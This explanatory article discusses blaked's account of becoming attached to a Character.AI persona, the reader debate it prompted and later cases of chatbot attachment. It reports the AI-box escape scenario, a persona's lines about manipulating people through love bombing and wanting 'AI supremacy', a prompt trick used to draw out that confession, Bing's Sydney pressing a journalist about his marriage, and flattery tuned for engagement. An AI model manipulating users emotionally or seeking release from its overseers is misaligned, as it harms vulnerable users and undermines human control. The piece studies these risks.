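# "How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI": blaked's account of falling in love with a chatbot

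## What happened between blaked and the chatbot

On 12 January 2023, a software engineer using the name blaked published "How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI", a long first-person post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning, philosophy and the dangers of AI. He wrote that over several days of conversation he had fallen in love with a chatbot character named Charlotte and begun planning to rebuild her with a better memory, even though he knew how such programs work. He had also believed for years that AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) was the greatest threat to human survival, but he now suspected that he would have helped Charlotte escape if she had been a real AGI. The post received 362 points and 222 comments, and no other post on the forum scored higher that month.

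LessWrong's index page *AI Persuasion* lists blaked's account among writings on how AI systems influence what people believe and do, but blaked mostly describes attachment. He missed the chatbot, sought it out and cared what became of it. His beliefs also changed, but only later, when he already strongly wanted them to.

### Chatbots at the end of 2022

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a conversation, the text is a dialogue and the model writes one side of it. The speaker on that side is a persona, a character shaped by a prompt, a company's design or the conversation so far. ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, had a polite default persona that blaked found bland and annoying.

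Character.AI, the service he used, let people make their own. A user typed a short description or greeting into a character's settings and started talking. If a reply disappointed, the user could regenerate it, which means asking the model for another version and keeping the one preferred, and could also rate the answers. blaked named the service only when readers asked, because he had not wanted to single out a provider. He thought it far better at conversation than anything else he had tried, and pointed out that its founders had worked on LaMDA, Google's own conversational model. (A Character.AI user's death later led the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI*, a podcast episode, to read the post aloud.)

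LaMDA had been in the news the summer before. Google had assigned one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to test the model for prejudice, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Lemoine came to believe it was sentient, or able to feel. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that he compared it to a human child and that Google put him on leave after he published transcripts. Google dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had broken its data security policies, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

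The post also draws on an older idea from AI safety, the AI box. In this scenario, researchers confine a dangerous AI to a computer and let it communicate only by text with a human keeper. The worry is that the AI could talk the keeper into releasing it, without having to break through any technical safeguards. The "hacking" in blaked's title refers to this kind of persuasion.

### From autocomplete to Charlotte

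blaked told the story in eight stages, numbered from 0. Stage 0 is contempt. He was a self-taught engineer with more than a decade in the industry, ran a small startup and had studied AI safety for a few years. Language models were "stupid autocompletes" to him, and he thought that arguing with one made as much sense as getting angry at a phone keyboard. Lemoine's case baffled him. An engineer, he assumed, could only believe such a thing if he did not understand what went on under the hood. This was the ordinary view at the time: Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found AI researchers agreed that Lemoine was wrong.

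In stage 1 the user still treats the model as a tool for emails and code, and checks everything it produces. Then he relaxes, chats about something else, gets a reply worthy of a clever person, and laughs. At that point, blaked wrote, "you're pretty much done for". He stressed that reading someone else's conversations does not have the same effect. Lemoine's published ones had not moved him, and he expected that most readers would feel the same about other people's best moments with a chatbot.

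He attributed much of stage 2 to the medium. The chat window looked just like one with a person at the other end, except that the chatbot never got tired or had to leave. When he stopped, he missed it, and he could easily go back. He had seen people online showing off their "AI waifus" (anime slang for fictional characters that fans adore as partners) and wanted to try it. So he set up Charlotte with a single line introducing her as "an AGI designed to provide the ultimate GFE". GFE means "girlfriend experience", a term from sex work for a paid encounter that imitates the affection of a relationship.

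blaked and Charlotte talked for hours about determinism, personal identity and whether the universe is a simulation, though he had expected shallow flattery and thought he would soon get bored. He normally discussed these subjects only with a few online friends. He said the conversation never turned sexual. Charlotte won him over by recognizing his sarcasm and returning it, sometimes with condescension, which he said few people he met could do.

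blaked has a good guess about why the character came out this way. A model continues the text it has, so a prompt that introduces an AGI makes clever replies more likely than one that introduces a girlfriend. With that prompt, the character also knows she is an AI. The word "AGI" probably explains some of what happened later too, since stories about very intelligent machines are often about whether someone will let the machine out.

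By stage 3 he was chatting for hours without a break and held two beliefs that did not fit together: that this was an autocomplete, and that he was talking to someone whose company he preferred to that of 99% of people. Charlotte asked from time to time whether knowing that she was an AI changed how he felt about her. He admitted in the end that she had passed his Turing test. (In Alan Turing's test a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. blaked later explained to a sceptical reader that he had meant only the feeling of talking to a personality, since he had known all along what she was.)

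He settled the conflict by reasoning that Charlotte was a character running on the AI's hardware, not the AI itself. He had once listened to the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argue that human personalities are also characters, stories that a mass of neurons keeps telling itself. If so, blaked was a character running on a brain, and either he and Charlotte both existed or neither did.

The argument is weaker than it seemed to blaked. Even if every self is a kind of story, it does not follow that every story about a person is a self. Hamlet is a character too, and nobody worries about his rights. blaked could have replied that Hamlet does not talk back. That is fair, but it would mean that the chatbot's replies persuaded him and that he used the metaphysical argument afterwards to justify what he already believed.

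The argument led him to credit everything brilliant in the conversation to Charlotte's personality and blame everything wrong on the clumsy system she was trapped in, so no bad reply could count against her. When a reply made no sense, he regenerated it a couple of times until a witty one appeared. He also noticed that he was working harder than she was to establish that she was real. She only had to say how terrifying she found the idea of being just a program, and he started consoling her.

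### The box and the plan

In stage 4, blaked had the AI box conversation without at first recognising it. Charlotte's replies contained moral questions but never a request to let her out. They raised whether sentient beings have a right to independence, and whether her kind should be equals or exist only as companions. The central question, as he gives it, was "Is it ethical to keep me imprisoned for your entertainment and pleasure?" He had just argued that she was as real as he was, so he had no comfortable answer. When he changed the subject, later replies returned to it. To him this felt like righteous indignation rather than a scheme, and he thought he was in the wrong.

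Lemoine had encountered something similar with LaMDA. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes a transcript in which the chatbot called itself a person, discussed its rights and said it feared being turned off. Both systems had learned from human writing, which had included scenes like this for decades.

blaked got out of the conversation by telling Charlotte that he could do nothing even if he wanted to, because he had no access to her source code or to the model's weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. She gave an "Oh well" and seemed resigned. He felt awful. It matters for the AI box reading that he refused on practical grounds. He had no key, so nobody, including blaked, knows what he would have done with one. His statement that he might have been "helpless to resist" is a guess about himself, made a few days later by someone still shaken.

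He called stage 5 "Privilege Escalation", which in computer security means gaining more access to a system than its owner granted. He wanted to fix Charlotte's memory. A language model can take into account only a limited stretch of recent text when it replies, called its context window. Once the window is full, the oldest messages drop out and the model can no longer use them. Charlotte would lose what he had told her after half an hour or so, which he compared to a relationship with someone who has severe amnesia. He tried pasting in summaries of earlier conversations, but this did not work very well.

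So he planned to study language models in earnest and find a design that could keep a whole relationship in memory. Since he could not get at Character.AI's weights, he would also export his chats and use them to fine-tune another model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of text, which shifts the model's weights so that its output resembles that text. This would have built traces of Charlotte into the model itself, instead of keeping them in a context window that lasts only as long as the conversation. He knew the copy would be imperfect. When he described the idea to Charlotte, the replies were ecstatic.

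A friend who heard the story afterwards pointed out that the chats were also a detailed record of what worked on blaked, who had been about to train a model on them.

As the daydream grew, he imagined that if he ever helped build an AGI, he would give it Charlotte's character and put her in charge of it. Once people could live on as software copies of their brains, he would explore the universe with her. He even thought this could make the AGI safer, because an algorithm would feel nothing for humanity, but a character might be sentimental about the man who had shaped her, and that could be the last thing to stop her from destroying the world. By the time he wrote the post, he called this absurd. He argued that an AGI would have complete control over any character it played and would use the character for its own goals, perhaps without the character "knowing".

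### How it ended

In stage 6 he had to restart the chat. He loaded the same one-line prompt, which he had left unchanged for fear of losing Charlotte, and asked her how she felt. She replied that she felt good, having found "a rather potent way to manipulate the minds of humans". She then described love bombing (showering someone with affection to gain influence over them) and how comfort and intimacy open people up to suggestion.

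The context window helps explain this. The new chat contained none of the earlier hours of conversation, only a sentence about an AGI and a girlfriend experience, so the model generated the rest of the character again. This time, blaked thought, the character was an escort who served many customers and had just finished her shift.

He also helped write the scene. When Charlotte would not reveal the purpose of her manipulation, he asked himself what he could type to make a confession the most likely next line of the story, and told her that they were offline and she could speak freely. She then confessed that she wanted "a new world order of AI supremacy". blaked understood that the model was drawing on popular fiction about AI, and he did not think he had discovered a hidden motive. He worried that people keep producing such fiction and that future systems would learn from it what humans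 expect an AI to be. Still, the coldness of the replies began to wake him up.

In Stage 7, blaked told Charlotte that she was not an AGI and that none existed yet. To convince her, he asked her to factor a four-digit semiprime (a product of two primes), because language models of the time were bad at arithmetic. She offered two factors, and he showed her from the last digit alone that they were wrong. He does not give the number, but suppose it was 2021, which is 43 × 47, and she answered 41 × 49. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, and 1 × 9 = 9, so 41 × 49 must end in 9 and cannot be 2021. Charlotte immediately agreed that she was not an AGI.

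Current models pass this test easily, so it would no longer break the illusion. Even then, blaked learned nothing new from it, since he had made up the AGI part himself, but it changed the story that the model was continuing. With the AGI part gone, he told Charlotte what had been happening to him, and the model, now playing a character who cared about his welfare, produced a warning. Charlotte said that people fall in love with an idea of a perfect partner and come to use an AI as an "emotional crutch", that the AI supplies whatever support they want, and that this usually turns out badly for them. She added that she could have been one of those AIs made to fall in love with their owners.

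blaked joked that an AI had "friendzoned" him. What persuaded him was the claim that his experience was common, because he could check it with a web search. He stopped, went back over how fast his feelings had moved, and broke off contact. He considered himself lucky. The same one-line character had drawn him in, frightened him and talked him out of it, and he had no reason to expect the last part to happen to the next person.

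He offered the story as a warning and said that there were "no conclusions", as it was all still too fresh. He also volunteered the facts that count most against generalising from it: the year had been bad for his industry, he was depressed, and he had just come out of a relationship. He asked readers not to make too much of this, since it would give them an easy reason to think they were immune. That is a reasonable point about readers' motives, but his circumstances are still relevant, and people who replied argued at length over how much they explained.

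### How far the account can be trusted

blaked is anonymous and made the account for this one post. The name turns Blake Lemoine's first name into a verb, and to be "blaked" is to have an AI do to you what LaMDA did to him. When a reader asked whether anyone could rule out a hoax, a user called plex replied that he had known blaked for a significant time, that blaked's concern about AI safety was serious and long-standing, and that the other details he could check fitted. plex also said he had coined "blaked", and blaked thanked him for encouraging him to publish, so plex had some stake in the post. plex said that blaked would have told the story as he experienced it, which is good evidence that blaked wasn't trolling but doesn't establish what the model wrote.

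Another reader asked which of Charlotte's lines were exact. blaked answered that all of them were, apart from a few minor edits, which he listed. One edit combined several replies into the question about being "imprisoned", which is the most dramatic line in the post and the heading of stage 4. The first reply asked only whether the whole conversation was artificial and set up for his entertainment, and he took the rest from the discussion of confinement that followed. Another edit changed the model's "If I were sentient" to "If I am sentient". blaked thought the context justified this, but it moves the line from a hypothetical towards a claim. Lemoine (2022) had followed a stricter rule in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. He merged several sessions into one interview and edited some of the human prompts, but left LaMDA's replies unchanged.

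Selection shaped the published replies more than editing did. blaked regenerated replies he disliked, and he estimates that he published less than 1% of what had impressed him.

One reader had tried the prompt on ChatGPT, got nothing like Charlotte, and found the story hard to believe. blaked then named Character.AI, linked to the character so that anyone could talk to her, and broke his abstinence to have a new conversation. He posted it in full, admitting that it was not her best. In it, Charlotte claims to value life and promises to return kindness, and blaked observes that a psychopathic AI would say the same. He noticed that the transcript made commenters more dismissive, as he had predicted, but one would also expect this reaction if the earlier conversations had been less remarkable than he remembered.

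The link let readers test Charlotte themselves. One of them, LGS, asked her six times how to bring a dead cow back to life, and most of the replies involved necromancy, séances and black magic. blaked also asked the question six times. Two of his replies said plainly that it could not be done, and another offered a "Resurrection" package from a shop. Each admitted suspecting the other of cherry-picking examples, but both could easily have been honest, because the model generated a new reply every time. Another visitor found Charlotte great fun on a first visit and far less so on the next.

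## How readers explained the attachment

blaked himself answered many of the more than 220 comments on *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*. By score, the post stands 17th in LessWrong's archive for the whole of 2023, a year in which people published 6,264 posts. Yet it does not appear in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the outcome of a yearly vote on which posts have held up. That ranking took in only posts with at least one written review and a positive vote total, 209 of them, and the archive shows no review for blaked's. Its absence is therefore no verdict on it.

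Most commenters believed blaked's account but disagreed about what had caused the attachment, and so about who else it could happen to.

### The warning

blaked offered the post as a warning, and many readers took it as one. The argument runs like this:

1. He understood how language models work and had studied AI safety for years.
2. He became attached to a chatbot within days anyway.
3. So understanding the technology gives weak protection.
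4. Charlotte had a short memory and no goals. A more capable system that wanted something from him would do better.
5. So an AI could win over the people guarding it, including people who knew the danger.

blaked's experience shows that someone who knows how a chatbot works can still fall for one, which blaked used to think was impossible. But a single case can't show how much that knowledge protects people on average. That would require knowing how many equally knowledgeable people talked to similar characters and felt nothing, and those people rarely write posts about it.

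One reader asked whether blaked would have been more guarded if he had known that Charlotte was extraordinarily capable. He said yes, but he expected her greater skill to more than make up for his caution. That is plausible, but it is a guess. The conclusion about guards also requires a guard to act on affection, which blaked's experience could not show because he had nothing to unlock.

Another commenter thought that people need some arrangement that forces a pause or makes access harder, because knowing how a trick works doesn't protect them in practice, though they often assume it will. This fits blaked's experience. His attachment began to weaken because he had to restart the chat and the character came back different.

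Other readers had similar stories. One had been online since the 1990s and had chuckled at every chatbot until Character.AI, but found its characters' tenderness so convincing that they were now trying to quit "cold turkey". Two years later, the same reader wrote that quitting had taken a few months and that they had stopped mostly out of boredom, because certain phrases nearly always produced the same sort of reply. Another reader had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2020 to simulate an interview with increasingly ridiculous questions. When the simulated guest broke down and started screaming, the reader felt the first symptoms of an anxiety attack, and calmed the character by explaining that it had been on a television prank show.

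Some commenters feared that an AI could do harm by appealing to people, even if it had no plan. One thought that an AI would find it far easier to manipulate people into wild actions than to invent nanotechnology or build self-replicating spacecraft, and could imagine the world ending because too many people went crazy in unprecedented ways. A user called CBiddulph agreed that AI might do great harm by "flailing around in ways that humans find highly appealing", and suggested that safety researchers stop using chatbots recreationally, since they were the sort of people who would find them fascinating. This worry rests on fewer assumptions than the one about guards, because the harm wouldn't require AGI or an escape, only many people spending a lot of time with something they like too much.

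Noosphere89 estimated a 70% chance that Vitor, a sceptical reader, would become attached to a chatbot as blaked had, "especially after 100 hours or so", and then extended the figure to all humans. The estimate was not based on data. Vitor replied that 100 hours was a lot, and that a person has to choose to continue after the first hour. Vitor would probably succumb too if locked in a cell with nothing else to talk to, the reply said, but that was a different claim.

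If 70% of people who talked to a chatbot for 100 hours became attached, but only 5% of users talked that long, then 3.5% of all users would be attached after 100 hours. Most people who reach 100 hours already enjoy talking to the chatbot, so a high rate of attachment among them would not be very surprising.

### What blaked brought to it

Vitor thought blaked was naive to suppose that anyone could easily become attached in this way. Vitor blamed emotional immaturity rather than loneliness, which other commenters had blamed. Vitor used the term for an open personality that takes ideas very seriously and has too little contact with the physical world. Vitor said they had grown more solid with age and were "confident I wouldn't fall for these AI tricks".

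blaked answered that this was literally what he would have said. Vitor was not impressed. How did blaked know that he had ever been at Vitor's stage? He was generalising from his own mind, as if all people stood somewhere on a single scale and he was merely further along it. Vitor called the reply a "fully general counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against any doubter, whether or not the doubter is right.

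Vitor has the better logical argument. If susceptible and immune people are equally likely to deny being susceptible, say nine times in ten, then a denial doesn't help tell them apart. blaked's reply means that Vitor can't take comfort from feeling immune, but it is no evidence that he would fall for a chatbot. blaked gave the same reply to DirectedEvolution, who felt nothing for ChatGPT and always had the sense of controlling both sides of the conversation. blaked wrote that he had been in exactly that position at stage 1.

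He had a better argument, that what draws people in differs from person to person. Talk of sentience had charmed Lemoine but would not have worked on blaked, who fell for sarcasm. This may well be true, but it makes the warning very hard to test, because whenever someone doesn't become attached, one can say they haven't met the right character yet.

LGS argued that blaked talked to the model as if he were courting it, just as Lemoine had. According to LGS, when a reply was slightly off, blaked changed the subject instead of challenging it, so the conversation kept feeling human. LGS insisted that Charlotte would immediately fail any properly run Turing test.

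Another commenter replied that this was not a mistake for someone who wanted "the ultimate girlfriend experience". The commenter argued that blaked already knew he was talking to an AI, so he had no reason to keep trying to prove it, and called this "willful self-deception in order to have a certain type of experience". blaked said this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words. He had expected to give the chatbot a lot of leeway and was surprised by how little it needed.

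It is odd that he agreed to this. Someone who deliberately deceives himself hasn't exactly been hacked, though he may find it harder to stop than he expected.

Ilio went furthest in this direction. If Charlotte was a character in a story, Ilio asked, who was writing it? The main writer was blaked's own brain, which had learned what to type to bring her out and, more importantly, which replies to keep. To give her independence, one would have to equip her with a model of his brain, and otherwise she would turn into a different Charlotte. (His plan to fine-tune a model on the exported chats would have gone some way towards this, since the chats recorded his choices.)

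### How much regenerating can do

Ilio's point about choosing replies can be expressed as a calculation, using a figure from LGS. LGS asked what shape of wet mark an ice cube would leave on warm sand if it melted while swinging like a pendulum from a string tied to a tree. The options were a circle, a square, a line or a point, and LGS wanted "a line". ChatGPT gave that answer in three of ten attempts, but in two of those it added that the line would be curved, which left roughly one sensible answer in ten.

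If each new reply has a one in ten chance of being good and the draws are independent, the chance that all *n* replies are bad is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one good reply is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for five tries and 65% for ten. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the model starts from the same text each time the user regenerates. A user who keeps only the best reply and forgets the rest will remember a much cleverer chatbot than the first drafts would suggest.

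This is an illustration and not a measurement of Charlotte's conversation, since the number comes from another chatbot and a reasoning puzzle. The puzzle was also rather bad, as LGS eventually conceded. One commenter argued that the answer was an ellipse, and another pointed out that the cube would stop swinging long before much of it had melted, so the answer should be a point. Banter has no single right answer either, and Charlotte probably pleased blaked far more often than one time in ten. He said he regenerated replies "a couple times", and if half of her replies were good enough, the original and two more tries would produce at least one good reply 88% of the time.

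The chance of success also varies between questions, which makes regenerating less effective. Suppose that every try fails on half of all questions, and each try has a one in five chance on the other half. The average is still one in ten, but five tries now succeed only 34% of the time. On the other hand, a reply that the user keeps stays in the context window, so choosing a witty line makes the next one more likely to be witty too. The simple formula leaves out this effect, which could matter more than the retries themselves over a conversation of several hours.

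Still, users can only choose among what a model offers. One reader gave ChatGPT the same prompt and got nothing like Charlotte. The commenter CalebZZZ said that even Character.AI characters with almost no description soon became clingy, and thought that the company had trained its model to make people dependent, but gave no evidence about the training. green_leaf's milder theory was that users' ratings reinforced whatever behaviour people liked, until some characters acted as likably as possible. In that case, the behaviour would result from both the site's design and its users' collective ratings.

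Later evidence doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyses the conversation in which Bing's chatbot declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose. It describes a feedback loop in which Roose's questions assumed the chatbot had feelings, and the replies mirrored and magnified that assumption. When he asked who had trained it, the chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in cryptography textbooks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages. This result would be expected if the user leads the conversation, but also if a company has trained the model to follow the user.

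*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a later LessWrong post, gives a better clue to where a chatbot's persona comes from. It addresses people whose chatbot has named itself and become interested in sharing its experience, and notes that "Nova" is a common choice. Users who have never met can't each have invented that name, so it probably comes from the model. blaked chose the name Charlotte, but some of her preoccupations may also have come from the model.

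### Whether "hacked" is the right word

One reader thought the title was wrong, arguing that blaked couldn't have written the article if his brain had been hacked, and that the chatbot hadn't even talked him out of his "unreasonable paranoia about AI". The reader also called brainwashing a myth, since regimes that attempt it always have to resort to force.

Any account of what happened has to fit the fact that blaked stopped and wrote a warning. This shows that he regained control, but not that he had it during the days when he was chatting for hours and planning a new career around Charlotte's memory. Published warnings are also a biased sample, because people who never stop don't write them.

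janus, who had spent hundreds of hours with language models, objected to something else. janus often felt better understood by simulated characters than by almost any human, and did not think it wrong to love one, leaving aside mental health and the security of a future AGI. People fall in love with characters in novels and dreams, after all. On this view the feeling needn't be a malfunction. *In defense of chatbot romance*, another post on the forum, includes the related argument that a chatbot can easily encourage its user to do other things, such as practise for an interview or plan a trip, which would be hard to build into Facebook.

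janus did think that the chat window created an illusion, and that one could break it. Some interfaces show a model's possible replies as a branching tree and let the user write anywhere in the text. In one branch a character turns out to be a man and in another a woman, or she was lying in one and sincere in the other. Nothing settled these facts beforehand, and the model makes them up when the story reaches them.

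blaked had seen the branches, since every regenerated reply is one, and had explained them away. He reasoned that he too would answer differently if someone sneezed or a neuron misfired. He even pasted replies from other branches into the chat, and Charlotte's response was that it made sense. janus pointed out that a few misfiring neurons could not change a person's entire past. blaked answered that one can still love someone who is confused about their past, and told janus not to underestimate how well people rationalise when they have a strong incentive.

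I find this the most informative exchange in the thread.

 blaked knew about the branching and used what he knew to build a defence of Charlotte, so his expertise gave him better excuses.

"Hacking" also implies a hacker, and it is hard to identify one here. Charlotte's confession about "AI supremacy" came from a new chat that included none of the earlier conversations, so it can't be evidence of a plan behind them. If manipulation requires intent, the model did not manipulate blaked, although a company that tuned a chatbot to keep people talking might have. His case may qualify if manipulation only requires bypassing someone's judgement, at least when Charlotte wrote something plaintive and he immediately consoled her.

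Several commenters preferred the broader meaning. One argued that text can do damage without a goal behind it if it scores highly enough on some measure, such as controversy. Another compared Charlotte to YouTube's recommendations. A third asked how much her resemblance to a person mattered, since Facebook holds people's attention without resembling one. blaked agreed that a filter on what people see could work too, but didn't know which was more effective.

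### How people used the post later

The warning made some people curious. One of the first responses was a request for blaked's exact prompt, which he found ironic. *On The Current Status Of AI Dating* cites his post among the discussions that got its author interested in the subject.

Nathan Labenz, who read the account aloud on The Cognitive Revolution in October 2024, had tried to reach blaked through LessWrong's moderators and heard nothing back. He wanted listeners to feel empathy for people who get into such a state. He also noted that longer context windows had largely solved the forgetting that frustrated blaked, and that chatbots could now speak with emotion in their voices. He would bet on Chinese hackers as the way a powerful model's weights would get out, but he also thought it possible that a "lonely, brilliant, but vulnerable researcher" at an AI company might come to believe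 it was their job to break the AI free, and leak the weights. This is a more realistic version of the old argument about guards, but blaked's story doesn't include such a leak.

Alice Blair's *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* (2025) lists skimming blaked's post as a "soft prerequisite" but is mostly about people who use chatbots to think. Blair asked o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, for deliberately deceptive arguments about machine learning. In an area she didn't know well, she could not find the flaw even after a hint about which step contained it. In areas she knew very well, the model failed to fool her. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that knowing a subject protects against bad arguments about it, while blaked's knowledge of language models did little to protect against affection for one.

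Blair's precautions include predicting beforehand how a conversation might change one's mind, and preferring actions that are easy to reverse. She lists a weakness for each. One reader proposed the simpler rule of never talking to language models, and deliberately offered no argument except that people should remember the option exists. Blair replied that the benefits were still worth the risk for her. When another reader brought up the frog that says "this is fine" until it boils, she set a reminder to check her judgement again in three months.

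In 2025 the forum was arguing about "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots. One participant cited blaked's case as a sign that an AI could talk researchers into releasing it. Another thought the explanation was more ordinary, that blaked lacked friends who were as much fun to talk to and Charlotte met that need. The same commenter disliked the word "brainwashing", arguing that cults keep very few of their recruits and attract people by offering something they value. The commenter instead compared blaked to someone who has been single for years, falls for a new acquaintance and moves cities to be with them. A critic replied that whole societies instil beliefs with anthems, parades and public prayer, so conditioning clearly works. *Janet must die*, a more alarmed post, groups cults with life-changing books and phones, and argues that friction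 has always limited such influences and that AI will remove it.

### Where the explanations part

Readers disagreed about whether understanding a model protects a person from becoming attached to it. Nobody in the thread showed that it makes a person immune, though it may still help despite blaked's case. A fair comparison would give people who can explain how a model produces its replies, and people who can't, the same hours with the same character and record who becomes attached.

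The thread can't show how common susceptibility is, because people with a story to tell were more likely to comment. Noosphere89's 70% and Vitor's confidence are both guesses. A better estimate would have to count the users who got bored and left.

To separate the effect of the chatbot's design from the effect of the user, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other constant, for instance by randomly assigning similar people to a warm or a bland chatbot. If blaked mostly created Charlotte's personality himself, people like him should fall for the bland chatbot too.

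Whether attachment leads to action matters most for the fear about guards, but blaked's story is least helpful on that question. He planned to rebuild Charlotte but broke off contact before building anything. The relevant cases involve attached people who had something to give up or unlock.

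## Later cases of attachment to chatbots compared

In the best-known cases since blaked's, people spent their evenings or money on a chatbot, or gave it their Reddit account. None of them was guarding a dangerous AI that they could release. The cases also differ on the points blaked's readers argued about, such as what the user knew, who made the persona and how the attachment ended.

### Romances that faded

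A month after blaked's post, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose tried the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It called itself Sydney. After more than an hour, it declared its love for Roose and told him that he was not happily married, as Chow (2023) recounts in *AI-Human Romances Are Flourishing*. Its replies used the word "love" more than 100 times, but Roose did not fall in love with it. Charlotte courted blaked much less, yet he fell in love with her, so a chatbot's declaration of love seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a user to fall in love. But Roose was a journalist testing a product in one sitting, and blaked might not have fallen for Charlotte either if he had stopped after an hour.

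Declarations of love had more effect on Jon Leibow, the reader of blaked's post who tried to quit Character.AI "cold turkey" and lost interest within months because the replies became predictable. Leibow had found Replika, an AI companion app, realistic but no more moving than helpful advice from a stranger online. On Character.AI, Leibow talked to fictional characters Leibow had admired for years, and their replies began to mention falling in love. This was more convincing because the conversations weren't sexual, as Leibow would have expected from a bot built for sex. Knowing that it was all "zeros and ones" did not help. Two years later, such sites affected Leibow no more than the chatbots of the early internet, though Leibow thought the next generation might bring the feeling back.

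The best-documented romance is that of Ayrin, a nursing student whom Hill (2025) profiled in *She Is in Love With ChatGPT*. In the summer of 2024, Ayrin typed four sentences into ChatGPT's settings, asking it to respond as a dominant, possessive and protective boyfriend. ChatGPT produced the name Leo. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week with him, and 56 hours in one week. Her husband was thousands of miles away, but she made friends easily. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, but she considered his effects on her life real. Hill also interviewed a software engineer who, like blaked, had become attached to a chatbot. He had ChatGPT play his old Replika girlfriend and give him coding advice with kissing emojis.

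A conversation with Leo lasted about a week before it filled the context window, which held around 30,000 words. The next version kept the outline of the relationship but lost the details. For example, an imaginary blonde called Amanda became a brunette, and Leo became chaste. Ayrin cried with friends as if after a breakup, stayed away for a few days, and then coaxed the new version back into character. By January 2025 she was on version 20 and paying $200 a month, partly because she hoped this version would last.

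Charlotte had also changed after a restart, and her boasts of manipulation began to weaken blaked's attachment. After his restart, Leo was only vague, and Ayrin knew how to restore him. The different outcomes may have depended largely on the first few replies after each restart, which are not a reliable safeguard.

Ayrin left Leo for other reasons. According to Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times's follow-up, Leo began agreeing with everything she said in January 2025, and she stopped trusting his advice. She had also founded a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and its members now kept her company around the clock. By the end of March she barely used ChatGPT. She developed feelings for a man in the group who also had an AI partner, told her husband she wanted a divorce, and cancelled her subscription in June.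 She still seemed to want constant company, since one of her calls with the new partner lasted more than 300 hours.

The New York Times found that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT around then to bring users back daily, and that the resulting flattery sent some of them into mental health crises. The same flattery bored Ayrin, and it might well have bored blaked too, since he had fallen for a character that talked back. Making a chatbot more agreeable therefore doesn't make every user attached to it.

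### When the company changes the chatbot

Replika changed its users' chatbot partners all at once. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that used to reciprocate now replied "let's change the subject". One user wrote on Reddit that it was as if "your partner got a damn lobotomy and will never be the same". Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

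*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023, using a language model to classify their mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that increase came from people posting four times as often, but the negative share also rose, from roughly 25% to 38%. The share barely moved in the same weeks of 2022. The posts can't show how the average user felt, since people who didn't mind the update had little reason to write.

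Users lost more than the sexual feature. Some who had no subscription, and so had never had it, also complained that their companion's personality had changed. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, meaning that the user no longer recognises the companion as the same one. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student complained that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. The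 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Many of the protesters were also angry that the company had taken away their choice, which isn't necessarily a sign of attachment to the model.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. Of these cases, this one is closest to the AI box, because people who cared about a model complained in public and persuaded the company that controlled it to bring it back. Nothing suggests that the model had planned this.

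The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though by then most people without a subscription couldn't choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remained available through the API, which programmers use to build their own software on it. Someone with blaked's skills could therefore have kept a GPT-4o companion going, which Character.AI had never allowed him to do with Charlotte.

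### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked extensively with a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His death led The Cognitive Revolution to discuss blaked's post.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that its product was dangerously designed and had contributed to her son's death. On 20 May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not establish what caused the death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true.

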